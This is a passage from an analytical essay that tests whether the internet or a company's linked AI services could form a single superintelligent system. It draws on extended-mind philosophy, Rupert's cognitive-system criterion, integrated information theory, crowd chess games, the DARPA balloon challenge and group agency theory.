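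A search engine meets some of these conditions. Many people rarely settle a factual question without one, but their access is less secure than Otto's access to his notebook. Smart (2017), in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, points out that the notebook contains Otto's information, whereas a phone usually only provides access to information stored elsewhere. Without a connection, the phone may be almost useless for this purpose. Trust is a bigger obstacle, because users often compare several results and reject some, and they have never before accepted most of what a search returns.

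A company's linked services have a stronger case for counting as part of a person's mind when they hold that person's own records. Someone who puts every appointment in an online calendar, checks it before making plans and never doubts it relies on it much as Otto relies on his notebook. Clark and Chalmers thought that certain files on a person's own computer might also qualify, and saw no reason in principle why another person could not play the notebook's role. In an unusually interdependent couple, for example, one partner might hold some of the other's beliefs.

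But these successes don't make the network a single system. Each extended mind is centred on one person. If a million people each had a reference site as part of their memory, there would still be a million minds, with one component in common. Someone who believes in an internet mind needs the reverse, in which people extend the machine's thinking. Smart calls this "human-extended machine cognition" and describes it as an entirely new form of cognitive extension. Otto's case does little to support it, because everyone already agrees that Otto has a mind for the notebook to extend.

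### Coupling and being a part

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa deny that Otto's notebook is part of his mind. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, they mainly object that Clark confuses being coupled to a thinker with being part of one. The nerve cells that lead to a muscle are coupled to it and make it contract, but they are not part of it. Always carrying a certain rock, using it often and trusting it completely would not make it part of a person's memory.

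Adams and Aizawa propose that a cognitive process must involve non-derived content, meaning that doesn't depend on a convention. A red light means "stop" because people agreed that it should, and the words in Otto's notebook get their meaning in a similar way. On their view, what the activity in his brain represents doesn't depend on any such agreement. Adams and Aizawa also argue that brains and tools process information according to different principles. In *The bounds of cognition* (2001), they had accepted that thinking could in principle extend beyond the brain, but held that nobody had shown that it does.

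Some of their evidence is out of date. They argued that brains differ from consumer electronics because brains can process language, recognise faces in varied conditions and make driving possible, while the devices could not. Software now does all three. This doesn't prove that software works as a brain does, but these abilities no longer support the distinction.

The requirement of non-derived content is also less of an obstacle for the human-machine network than for a notebook, because the network includes people. Vold (2015), in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, makes a similar point: if Otto relied on his partner's memory instead of a notebook, the external resource would be a brain, which has non-derived content. But the objection about coupling remains, because two people who remember things for each other are two cooperating thinkers unless there is some further reason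 to count them as one.

Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) that minds like ours can already extend into the world. Much of the dispute is about which side has the burden of proof, and Adams and Aizawa concede that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive. Their objection still works against the quick argument that people and the internet form one system because people depend on the network and it responds to them. People also depend on the electricity grid, which responds to how much power they use.

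### Rupert's criterion

The philosopher Robert Rupert offers a better test for this purpose, because it does not start from a person and can apply to parts in any location. In *What Is a Cognitive System?* (2019), he argues that the mechanisms in a brain form a single system because they contribute together, in overlapping combinations, to many forms of intelligent behaviour. The mechanism that detects edges in a scene, for example, helps a person to avoid a chair, read a sign and recognise a friend, working with different mechanisms each time. Rupert thinks this recombination explains why people can switch so easily between tasks.

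His criterion turns the idea into a calculation:

1. List the mechanisms that have made a distinctive contribution to any form of intelligent behaviour, and form every group of two or more.
2. For each group and each form of behaviour, work out how likely some of its members are to contribute when the rest do.
3. Rank these probabilities and find the natural gap between the high ones and the low ones.
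4. Count how often each mechanism appears in the entries above the gap.
5. Rank the mechanisms by this count and find the gap in that list. The mechanisms above it make up the cognitive system.

Four mechanisms and one form of behaviour give 50 probabilities. For n mechanisms the number is 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1, which is nearly 3.5 billion when n is 20. No one could do the full calculation for the internet, but a simplified case shows how it would apply to a search engine.

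Suppose a search engine has three internal mechanisms: a program that interprets the query, an index of pages and a program that ranks the results. All three contribute to every search. The engine has 1,000 users, each of whom makes one in every thousand searches, and no search involves two users. The table covers only pairs.

| Pair | Probability that the first contributes when the second does | Probability that the second contributes when the first does |
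|---|---|---|
| Ranking program and index | 1 | 1 |
| Ranking program and one user | 1 | 0.001 |
| One user and another user | 0 | 0 |

The ranking program appears in 1,004 of the high entries, two for each of the other two internal mechanisms and one for each of the 1,000 users. Each user appears in only three. Because of this gap, the criterion groups the three internal mechanisms together and leaves each user out. A user's searches depend on the ranking program, which hardly ever depends on any one user.

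The result changes if the 1,000 users count as a single mechanism, "the crowd", because the crowd contributes to every search and so is inside the system. Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, describes a similar difficulty for arguments like Clark and Chalmers's, which either let far too much count as cognitive or reach a stalemate over how finely to describe the roles that things play. Rupert's account gives some reason to prefer the finer description. He excludes light from the visual system, although vision always uses it, because light is not a persisting mechanism and each bit of it contributes only once. A stream of clicks from changing users is rather like this, although the same user often comes back.

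Rupert also requires a reasonably wide range of intelligent behaviour. A tool that helps with only one task appears in few high entries, so it doesn't count as part of the system. This counts against a search engine that only finds pages, and in favour of one that also translates, calculates and writes answers.

A company's linked services are the strongest candidate under this criterion. If the same language model and database help to sort mail, translate documents, plan journeys and answer questions, they contribute to many abilities in changing combinations. A program that only predicts bus arrivals would probably not belong to the system, so the system might include only the components that the company's services share.

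Calculations across the whole internet would be more likely to find many separate clusters than one. The activity of a Brazilian bank's fraud filter is almost no guide to whether a Norwegian ferry timetable is contributing to the same task. Routers and cables contribute to everything online, but oxygen likewise contributes to everything a brain does, and Rupert leaves it out because it also contributes to every other process in the body. The packet network similarly carries films, spam and faulty software updates as readily as answers to questions.

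The criterion can be met in one direction but not the other. Rupert leaves open that a phone might be part of someone's cognitive system if it regularly helped with many kinds of task alongside a changing set of other parts. A search engine could then be part of a heavy user's cognitive system without the user being part of the search engine's. Schneider's fourth premise concerns people becoming part of the machine, which is harder to establish than the machine becoming part of a person's cognitive system.

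Rupert's probabilities don't require the mechanisms to affect each other. Two people who have never met might always give to the same charity in the same weeks because both respond to its advertisements, and a high probability would link them. Rupert accepts this because two isolated mechanisms in a brain can still belong to one mind. Online, however, a popular event can make thousands of unrelated services busy at once, and someone calculating the probabilities carelessly could mistake this for unity. Avoiding this mistake requires counting contributions to the same piece of intelligent behaviour rather than activity at the same time.

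Rupert also argues from simplicity. Psychologists have explained a great deal by treating the individual as the thinker. Their explanations already include the individual's use of outside tools, so adding a larger thinker made of the person and the tools only repeats what is there. Someone who posits an internet mind should therefore name something it explains that the people, programs and their interactions do not. Rupert nonetheless allows for several gaps in the ranking, which might mean that one system is nested inside another.

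### The exclusion rule

Integrated information theory rules out such nesting. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed it as a theory of consciousness, but Rupert sets consciousness aside and suggests that the theory's measure of unity might also identify cognitive systems. The measure, called phi, is roughly the amount of information a whole system has about its own causes and effects beyond what its parts have separately.

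An early version of phi is easy to work out for two switches that can each be on or off. Suppose each switch copies the other's previous position. The pair's present state then reveals all 2 bits of its previous state. Either switch alone reveals nothing about its own previous position, so the whole has 2 bits that the parts lack. If each switch copies its own previous position instead, the pair still reveals 2 bits, but each switch accounts for one of them, so the whole adds nothing and phi is zero.

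By this measure, almost any group of things that affect each other is integrated to some degree, including two people in conversation. Under Tononi's exclusion rule, when systems overlap, only the one with the highest phi counts as conscious. Each speaker's brain is far more integrated than the pair, so there are two minds in the conversation and no third one made of both.

The rule makes it hard for any system that includes people to qualify. If, to use invented numbers, a user's brain has a phi of 100 and the user and a search engine together have a phi of 2, only the brain counts. A larger network containing that brain would need a phi above 100, but people connect to the internet through eyes, ears and fingers, which carry much less information than the connections within a brain. Nodes that only send or only receive information are even less likely to qualify, because later versions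 of the theory require each part to both affect the rest of the system and be affected by it.

Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch hold that phi, integrated information theory's measure of consciousness, depends on the physical machinery, not the software, and that conventional computers have very little of it whatever programs they run. On this view, even a highly capable network of a company's AI services, running in a data centre without people, would not be a single conscious subject.

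How much this matters for the second premise depends on why narrow connections should disqualify a system. Chalmers once suggested that consciousness stays in the head because it needs direct access to information at a very high rate. Vold replies that the parts of a working system can run at different speeds, like the parts of a mechanical watch, as long as each does its job at the right time. Similarly, Clark and Chalmers imagine a woman whose brain retrieves memories over a slow internal link, and hold that she still believes what she remembers. A system with slow connections may therefore still be a single problem-solver, even if those connections count against its having a single stream of experience.

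The rule also has the strange consequence that gradually improving the connections between people could stop every member of a group from being a separate conscious subject, although almost nothing had changed inside their heads. This would happen once the group's phi exceeded that of its most integrated member. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has pressed this objection. Defenders of the theory can accept the consequence, but it makes the rule a poor reason on its own for rejecting a group mind. The rule is even weaker when applied to cognition, because Tononi bases exclusion on the claim that every experience has definite boundaries, and problem-solving has no obvious parallel. For example, a bookkeeper can do the accounts as part of a department that also does them.

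### Schwitzgebel's conscious nation

Schwitzgebel argues that a group can be conscious even if its parts are scattered and its members are themselves conscious. *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015) is addressed to materialists, who hold that minds are entirely physical. Most of them would agree that an alien could be conscious without a brain like ours. Schwitzgebel imagines one species whose thinking takes place in detachable limbs that exchange signals, and another whose heads contain colonies of insects instead of nerve cells. If these aliens spoke and acted intelligently, he argues, denying that they were conscious because of how their parts were arranged would be prejudice.

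He then compares them with the United States. Its people exchange huge amounts of information, and the country monitors its borders, responds to threats, keeps records of itself and negotiates with other countries. He argues that it has the kinds of properties that materialists usually take as signs of consciousness. He does not insist that it is conscious, and a reader can instead conclude that something is wrong with materialism.

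One reply is that no conscious being can have other conscious beings as parts. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed a rule of this kind in the 1960s, and Ned Block produced a counterexample. Suppose tiny conscious aliens build spacecraft that behave exactly like elementary particles, and a person's body gradually replaces its ordinary matter with them. The person would behave as before, and it seems arbitrary to say they would lose consciousness because their body now contained conscious aliens.

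In a reply to Schwitzgebel, François Kammerer proposes a narrower rule, roughly that a group is not conscious if its apparent intelligence depends on its members having an idea of the group. Soldiers and voters act as they do partly because they have an idea of the United States, whereas Block's aliens need no idea of the person they make up. The rule gives less reason to exclude the internet, because someone who clicks on a search result is usually thinking about the result, not the network.

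Christian List accepts that organisations can be agents, but he uses integrated information theory to argue that they are probably too poorly integrated to be conscious. His argument leaves open whether they are single systems in some other respect.

The comparison with a nation is more useful for answering objections than as evidence that the internet is one mind. It shows that a larger mind could have parts that are far apart or have minds of their own. But Schwitzgebel's case for the United States relies on things the country does as a unit, such as signing a treaty or sending an army, and the internet has no body that acts for it. A company with linked AI services does act as a unit, but so does a company without any AI, so its ability to sign contracts isn't evidence that its AI services think together.

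### Which candidates pass

The tests give conflicting results partly because they concern different kinds of unity. Clark and Chalmers's conditions identify additions to a person's mind, Rupert's criterion identifies a group of mechanisms with a shared range of abilities, and the exclusion rule identifies a subject of experience.

| Test | A search engine with its users | One company's linked services | The whole internet |
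|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Chalmers's conditions | Partly, as an extension of some users | Yes for some personal records, as part of the user's mind | No |
| Adams and Aizawa's objection | No, because coupling does not make the users and the engine one thinker | No, unless the processing meets their standard for cognition | No |
| Rupert's criterion | Possibly for the engine, but not with its individual users | Probably, for a shared core of models and databases | No |
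| The exclusion rule | No, because each brain counts separately | No, if ordinary computers have very low phi | No |

The second premise is therefore most plausible for a company's linked services and least plausible for the whole internet. Only Rupert's criterion supports treating even these services as a system in their own right, and it would probably exclude some of the company's components. A successful argument would also apply better to the machines than to the people who use them, so the system would lack most of the human knowledge and judgement that make the whole internet look so capable.

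This could change without any new kind of technology. If services from rival companies came to rely on one another for many different tasks, Rupert's probabilities would rise across company boundaries, and one system might then have several owners. A company can look for this kind of integration among its own services because it has records of which programs contributed to each task. For a system with several owners, a researcher would first have to identify the companies involved and then get records from all of them.

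## Whether it outperforms humans widely enough

Even if some part of the network forms a single system, the third premise requires that system to greatly outperform humans in nearly all domains. The network's achievements often either span many domains without greatly exceeding human performance or greatly exceed it in only a few. Wikipedia covers more subjects than any scholar could master, but its rules forbid contributors from publishing their own discoveries there, so on most subjects it can't go beyond what specialists already know.

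The answer also depends on whether the internet has to outperform one person, the best team of experts or everyone alive. People who disagree about the premise have often chosen different comparison groups.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster, like a lawyer who reads a long contract in a second. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller intellects, like an enormous and well-run law firm. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, like a lawyer who notices problems that no human lawyer would notice.

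*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, explains that the three forms differ in "direct reach" but have the same "indirect reach". Each is best at different tasks, but any could eventually create the others. For instance, a large enough group of people could invent a faster mind. The claim about the internet concerns the present, so only direct reach counts here.

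The human-machine network is a candidate for collective superintelligence. According to *SRG 4*, from the same reading group, Bostrom names the whole internet as a network of people that might become superintelligent. He expects such networks to improve through better communication and incentives, less bureaucratic failure and better ways of combining what people know.

However, he requires a collective superintelligence to vastly outperform any current cognitive system, including any current collective, across many very general domains. By "current" he means the early twenty-first century. He adds that humanity today might be approaching superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, when people lived in small bands.

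The human-machine network of 2014 is among the systems that a superintelligence must vastly outperform to meet Bostrom's threshold. That network therefore could not qualify, and today's would have to be vastly better than it. Outperforming any number of individuals would not be enough. Someone who calls the internet a superintelligence can fairly answer that the general definition refers only to human performance. But many older institutions also outperform individuals, so under that definition they would count as superintelligences too.

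Bostrom also distinguishes between the internet as a possible backbone for a loosely integrated collective superintelligence and, in a passage reproduced by organism.earth, as a possible "virtual skull housing an emerging unified super-intellect". He thought it at least conceivable that a web full of computing power lacked only one crucial ingredient, and that adding it could set off explosive growth.

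Evidence that people do remarkable things together online, like Vinge's example of system administrators on Usenet, supports only the idea of a loose collective, in which the connected people and programs do the thinking.

### Weyl's superintelligence

Glen Weyl sets a much lower threshold. According to the Harvard Gazette, he counts corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as superintelligence because they have capabilities that humans lack on their own. The Columbia Data Science Institute, which hosted a second lecture by Weyl on 1 December 2025, quotes his slogan "we are the superintelligence" and adds markets to the list.

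One of his examples is Kaizen, the Japanese system in which factory workers receive carefully chosen information about the rest of the production process. No worker can know everything about making a car, but one who understands the neighbouring stages can find improvements that a manager would miss.

Another is common knowledge, which Weyl illustrates with *The Emperor's New Clothes*. Before the child laughs, everyone in the crowd can see that the emperor is naked, but nobody knows whether the others see it too. After the laugh, everybody knows that everybody knows, so the crowd can act on what each member already knew privately. This is a capability of the group, since one person could not have gained it by seeing better.

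Weyl's examples don't show that collectives are superior to humans in nearly all domains. They show that collectives can do things individuals can't, which is also true of two people carrying a piano. Weyl also defines intelligence differently from Bostrom. He cares less about whether a system completes a task as a human would than about whether it monitors its own functioning and responds to information with an internal logic. A religion might meet that definition well for centuries and still be unable to design a bridge.

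He also views the internet less favourably than collectives. He argues that social media often destroys common knowledge. He cites paid commenters who flood Chinese platforms with distractions, and research showing that people in Western countries badly misjudge how tolerant their political opponents are of violence. A society of well-informed people can become less able to act together if they are wrong about one another. He recommends deliberately designed remedies such as Community Notes, which attaches a correction to a post only when people with different perspectives rate the correction as helpful.

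### Why a corporation is not a superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of machine superintelligence since the early 2000s, rejects the comparison between corporations and superintelligences. He accepts that corporations are strongly superhuman at work that many people can do in parallel, such as designing an airliner. At other tasks, they perform at about the level of a talented person. He imagines a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010. It could pick its strongest player, but thousands of weaker colleagues would add little to that person's game, and the company would lose to the world champion.

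Yudkowsky also points out that people can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following. Someone playing chess against a far stronger program can't do this, because any move by the program that looks like a mistake is probably a good one that the person doesn't understand. A comment on AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* illustrates the difference by noting that a company's share price often rises when it fires its chief executive or abandons a policy that investors had long known was a mistake.

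Markets, Weyl's strongest example, do better than companies on this test, but they are superhuman only in a narrow domain. Large short-term movements in share prices are very hard to predict from public information, so a market can be better at pricing than almost anyone who trades in it. But according to the same comment, nobody knows how to get a market to design a new kind of nuclear reactor and be confident that no human could suggest a better one.

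The argument from visible mistakes relies on a stricter standard than Bostrom's definition. A system could greatly outperform humans and still make an occasional error that a human would notice. The argument from Go is stronger against the third premise, because it covers a whole class of tasks in which adding people hardly helps.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, explains the limit in terms of breadth and height. A rocket company employs specialists in engines, aerodynamics, structures and electronics, and no one person could be so good at all four. Together they give the company a superhuman range, but in each speciality it is only about as good as its best specialist. The internet connects experts on Byzantine coins, sewing machine repair and rare cancers, which makes it far broader than any company but doesn't make the coin expert any better at coins.

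Groups can also perform somewhat better by collecting many ideas and keeping the best. Miles simulated people whose ideas vary in quality around an average of 100, with a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds fall between 80 and 120. The expected results below assume that each person contributes one idea independently and that the group always recognises the best one.

| People | Average quality of the best idea |
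|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 8 billion | 228 |

Miles gave lower figures in his video, about 125 for 100 people and 135 for 1,000. Those would fit a standard deviation of about 10, which is smaller than the spread he described, but his conclusion holds either way. With the spread he described, the first 100 people add 50 points and the next 900 add only 15.

The model also overestimates what groups can do, because people educated in the same way tend to have the same ideas, and a group doesn't always recognise its best one. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo won a game against the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that a professional commentator at first took for a mistake. A committee of strong players would probably have rejected that move if someone had proposed it.

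This limit is weakest where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A programmer who gets five suggested fixes from strangers can test all five and keep the one that works, even if the programmer would never have thought of it. The network should therefore come closest to superhuman performance in tasks such as finding bugs, identifying an object in a photograph or locating a rare book. It should do worse at tasks such as choosing a national economic policy, where nobody can test every proposal.

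### Two limits on adding people

Averaging many guesses can produce a better estimate than almost any of the guesses alone. AI Impacts describes a 1924 experiment in which group averages were more accurate than individual estimates of an object's weight, and larger groups did better than smaller ones. Averaging works because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel out, but it doesn't remove errors that everyone shares.

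A short formula shows how much this matters. Suppose n people make estimates with equally large typical errors, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error gives no clue to another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always make the same error. If σ² is the variance of one person's error, the variance of the average is:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

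With m fully independent people, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people that the crowd is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Suppose 1,001 people online estimate the height of a tower from a photograph, and each is typically wrong by 10 metres. If their errors were independent, the average would typically be wrong by about 30 centimetres. But a misleading camera angle pushes many of them in the same direction, so the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.1. The crowd is then about as accurate as 10 independent people (1,001/101), and its average is typically wrong by more than 3 metres.

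Adding more people would hardly help, because m approaches 1/r as n grows. Everyone on Earth looking at the same photograph would be equivalent to only 10 independent people. Showing some of them a picture from another angle would help much more. If this reduced the correlation to 0.01, the original 1,001 people would be equivalent to 91 independent ones.

The internet can raise or lower the correlation between people's errors. Bringing together people with different training and experience should lower it, but showing them the same popular posts and one another's answers should raise it. The number of people online is therefore a poor guide to how good their combined judgement is.

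The second limit concerns speed. Many tasks have some parts that people can do at the same time and others that have to wait. If a fraction s of the work must happen in sequence and n people share the rest equally, the group works faster than one person by a factor of:

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer engineering, the part of a job that can't be shared limits how much extra workers can speed it up. Suppose a historian needs 95 hours to read an archive and then 5 hours to write a conclusion, and only the reading can be shared. Ten readers would make the whole job about 7 times as fast, a hundred about 17 times, and a thousand about 19.6 times. Adding readers could never make it more than 20 times as fast, because the writing would still take 5 hours. The law also leaves out the time people spend explaining things to one another.

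A speed superintelligence would avoid this limit because it would also write faster. A network of people could not avoid it, and organisations are often slower than their members. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a thief who takes chewing gum from a shop. An employee can react at once, but no faster than anyone else would. Any intelligence the company itself adds comes in the months beforehand, when it decides on staffing and procedures.

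Amdahl's law applies to a task of fixed size, however, and groups often use extra people to take on a bigger one. A thousand readers might read a thousand archives in the time one person takes to read one, even though they can't finish a single archive a thousand times as fast. The human-machine network's clearest advantage over individuals is that it can handle an enormous volume of work when people can divide it.

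Science can be used to test whether a greater volume of work leads to deeper work, but the evidence is hard to interpret. In the discussion below the same notes, a participant said he had checked four lists of significant advances and found that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He said the number of scientists grew by about the same factor, so major advances did not become more frequent. Another participant, who had worked on graphene, replied that scientists do the easy experiments first. The earliest graphene paper needed a few wires and a simple measurement, whereas later ones needed several flawless layers in precise positions. The first participant had not put his analysis online, and historians who compile lists of great advances may give each period similar space regardless of how much its scientists achieved.

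### Chess against the World

In the best-known contest between one person and an online crowd, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game against "the World" in 1999. Anyone could vote on the World's next move, and the World played whichever move got the most votes. The game lasted four months. In *Kasparov versus the World*, Nielsen (2007) counts about 50,000 voters from more than 75 countries, with over 5,000 voting on a typical move.

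Many of the World's players were weak. On one occasion, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves, and moves that experts considered obviously bad sometimes got as much as 10%. But the World played so well that Kasparov often couldn't tell who was ahead. He said afterwards that he had put more energy into this game than into any other in his career. The World resigned after move 62, when 51% voted to do so, according to Microsoft (1999).

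Voting alone doesn't explain this performance. In 1996 the former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an internet crowd that also chose its moves by vote. For Kasparov's game, Microsoft set up a discussion forum and appointed four young players to recommend moves, including Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion. In *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (1999), Krush recalls that Kasparov had apparently suggested using junior players to advise his opponents.

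Besides recommending moves, Krush collected the best ideas from the forum and from strong players who wrote to her, and published them as a tree of possible moves and replies. Anyone could see which lines people had already refuted, so they didn't waste time analysing them again. Her tenth move was new to chess, and Kasparov called it an important contribution to the game. The World followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, even when the other three advisers disagreed.

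Nielsen concludes that the World became stronger than any of its members, and arguably stronger than any player in history except Kasparov at his peak. He also notes that the World discussed its plans in public, and that Kasparov used these discussions extensively. A player who can read the opponent's analysis knows which threats the opponent has seen or missed, so Kasparov's win doesn't prove that he was the better player under equal conditions.

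But the World also had analysis from Russian grandmasters, and some of its members ran chess programs. Kasparov sometimes consulted two other players. One game between two partly hidden teams can't support a precise ranking, and nobody measured how well Krush would have played alone with the same amount of time. The game shows that a well-organised crowd with expert help could challenge the best player in the world, but not that it could outperform him by a wide margin.

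The ending also shows the danger of depending on one coordinator. Later computer analysis showed that the World could still have drawn after 50 moves. At move 54, the other three advisers recommended moves that would have kept the draw, but the voters followed Krush, whose move lost. At move 58, Krush's recommendation arrived late because of an email problem, and the voters chose a weaker move. Microsoft then threw out the vote on move 59 because people had voted more than once.

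A larger crowd did better in 2025, when more than 143,000 people played against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, on Chess.com. The game used freestyle rules, in which the pieces on the back row start in an unusual order, so neither side could rely on memorised openings. Each side had 24 hours for a move, and the crowd again decided by vote. Chess.com had expected Carlsen to win comfortably, but after 32 moves the crowd forced a draw by repeatedly checking his king.

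The draw is impressive for a crowd made up mostly of amateurs, but it is weak evidence that the crowd was Carlsen's equal. Strong players often draw when they have plenty of time, even against somewhat stronger opponents. Some of the 143,000 voters may also have used a chess program. Current or former world champions beat internet crowds in 1996, 1999 and 2024, when Viswanathan Anand won against nearly 70,000 people. The crowds' best result in these four games was a draw, which is far from greatly outperforming the best humans.

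### Ten red balloons

In a different kind of contest, an online crowd easily beat what any one person could have done. On 5 December 2009, the American defence research agency DARPA put up ten red weather balloons at undisclosed places across the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to report all ten locations. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won in just under nine hours.

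The team's main invention was a payment scheme that set aside up to $4,000 for each balloon. The first person to report the correct location would get $2,000, whoever had invited the finder would get $1,000, whoever had invited that person would get $500, and so on, halving each time. However long the chain, the payments for a balloon would total less than $4,000, so the team could never owe more than the prize.

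If only the finder got paid, Ben would have a reason not to tell Chloe about the contest, because she might find a balloon before he did. Under the MIT scheme, inviting her gave him a second way to earn money without reducing his reward for finding a balloon himself. People who lived nowhere near a balloon also had a reason to take part, because they might know someone who did. The team recruited almost 4,400 people in the 36 hours before the balloons went up.

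The team also had to filter out made-up locations that some people sent in. Motives other than money could work too. A Georgia Tech team that promised to give its winnings to charity came second with nine balloons.

The search was superhuman in reach, because no individual can look at the whole country in a day. But each step was easy. A person recognised a red balloon and reported where it was, and the team could check the report. Like most of the network's clearest successes, the task was easy to divide and its answers were easy to check. Finding the balloons in nine hours is weak evidence of how well the network would do on tasks that lack those two features.

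The balloon search and the chess games also differ in how much of the result came from the network itself.

| Contest | What the online crowd supplied | What particular people designed |
|---|---|---|
| Karpov, 1996 | Votes | The voting system |
| Kasparov, 1999 | Votes, ideas and computer analysis | The voting system, the forum, the panel of advisers and Krush's analysis tree |
| Carlsen, 2025 | Votes and discussion | The voting system and the rules of the game |
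| Balloons, 2009 | Invitations and sightings | The payment scheme and the checks on reports |

Some of the organisation grew without a plan. Nobody at Microsoft told Krush to build her analysis tree, and the St Petersburg grandmasters joined in unasked. But a person had to invent each method that made the crowd effective, and someone had to set up the contest to give the crowd a goal. When the same kind of crowd could only vote, it lost easily. This is good evidence that people can organise an internet crowd into a strong problem-solver for one purpose, but much weaker evidence that the network is one when nobody has organised it.

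### Do groups have general intelligence?

Winning several contests would still not show that a group was intelligent in general. Psychologists infer general intelligence in individuals from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In 2010 Anita Woolley and her colleagues reported the same pattern in small groups.

In two studies, 699 people worked in groups of two to five on varied tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and in the first study a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. The same factor helped to predict how well a group would play draughts against a computer. It correlated only weakly (0.15) with the members' average intelligence, and more strongly with how well they could read other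 people's emotions and how evenly they took turns to speak.

If this is right, a group can have a general ability that its members' abilities don't explain. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta disputed this in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, they found that members' individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences in ability between groups, and that turn-taking had no benefit.

In 2021 Christoph Riedl and colleagues combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor and concluded that the way members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. Their analysis used much more evidence than either earlier paper, but Woolley co-wrote it, so it isn't an independent check on her original finding. Some groups do seem more capable than others over a range of tasks, but how much of this comes from cooperation rather than the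 members' own ability remains in dispute.

Even on the most favourable reading, the factor gives little support to the third premise, because it describes differences between groups and doesn't show that groups outperform individuals. Some groups could still be consistently better than others even if every group did worse than its best member. The groups were also tiny, and a network of billions of people who mostly never speak to one another has no equivalent to taking turns around a table.

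AI Impacts lists several older experiments in which groups outperformed individuals, including tests of mazes, vocabulary and logical puzzles. However, in a 1938 study, groups did better at solving crosswords but not at making them, and in a 1952 study, groups of four did no better than pairs at twenty questions.

Part of the groups' advantage doesn't require cooperation. If each person has a 25% chance of solving a puzzle and the group adopts any correct solution, a group of four has a 68% chance of success, because it fails only when all four members fail. Cooperation adds something only when the group beats the best result the same number of people would get working separately. Experimenters can make this comparison with four people in a room, but it is much harder with the internet, because nearly everyone who might work separately already uses it.

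### When one program rivals the crowd

Until recently, the main alternative to an online crowd was an expert, but now it is often a single AI system. Chess has already gone through this change. In 1999 chess programs helped the World but were useless in the final stage of the game. Today a free program on an ordinary phone can beat any human champion. A crowd that draws with Carlsen is therefore far weaker than one program, and could match it only by copying its moves. Similarly, if Yudkowsky's imaginary company let a program play Go on its behalf, it would win, but its thousands of employees would contribute nothing to the win.

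Forecasting is closer to the open-ended problems that the internet is supposed to be good at. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asks people for the probability of future events and combines their answers into a crowd forecast. In its summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, an AI system built by the British company Mantic came eighth out of more than 500 entrants. It beat nearly all of the individual forecasters, but that ranking alone does not show that it beat the crowd forecast.

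The difference comes from averaging. Suppose two people forecast an event that then happens, one giving it a 60% chance and the other 90%. A common scoring rule squares each forecast's distance from the outcome, so their penalties are 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085. If they average their forecasts first, they get 75% and a penalty of 0.0625. Under this rule, the average forecast never does worse than the forecasters do on average, and it does better whenever they disagree. A crowd's combined forecast can therefore beat most of its members, so a program that ranks high among those members may still lose to the combined forecast.

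A fair test would compare the program with the crowd forecast on the same questions at the same time, and would hide the crowd forecast from the program. Otherwise, the program could start from the crowd's work, as Kasparov did when he read the forum. The reverse problem is also growing. If many human forecasters ask a chatbot before they answer, the crowd forecast already includes the judgement of AI systems, and the forecasters' errors may be correlated because they consulted the same few models.

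Better AI systems affect the third premise in two ways. They make the human-machine network they belong to more capable, so it may come to outperform unaided humans in far more domains than it did in 1999. But they also make it harder to credit the network, because its best answer may be one model's answer. To show that the network adds something, a researcher would have to find that the model, the crowd and the rest of the web working together did much better than the model alone over a wide range of tasks.

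## Whether it has goals of its own

The premise that the network pursues goals of its own is the hardest of the six to defend. Thousands of strangers helped MIT find ten balloons, but only because DARPA had offered a prize. Completing a task therefore doesn't show that the network has goals of its own. Anyone who defends the premise needs a test for whether a system has goals at all, and philosophers disagree about how demanding that test should be.

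### What makes a group an agent

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give three conditions for being an agent:

1. It has representations, which are states that depict how things are.
2. It has motivations, which are states that specify how things should be.
3. It can process both and act on them, so that it changes its surroundings when they don't match its motivations.

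One of their examples is a small robot that moves around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. It is barely an agent, but it meets all three conditions. A group agent is a collective that also meets them, and a company can do so through ordinary business. Its accounts show that sales have fallen, its budget sets a sales target, and its managers cut prices.

The human-machine network contains an enormous number of representations, such as maps, encyclopaedias and price lists. It also contains people and firms that act on their own motivations. But nothing connects the representations and motivations for the network as a whole. A weather site can forecast a flood while an estate agent's site advertises houses in its path and a travel site sells hotel rooms there. Each site's owner wants something and acts on some information, but nobody uses the forecast and the listings together to decide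 what the network should do.

A defender could reply that people also have conflicting desires and keep some of what they know in separate compartments. This is true, but a person has one body and can't both go to a party and stay at home, so they have to settle the conflict. A group has no single body that makes it do this, so it needs a procedure for turning its members' views into something it can act on, which is harder than it sounds.

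### When a majority contradicts itself

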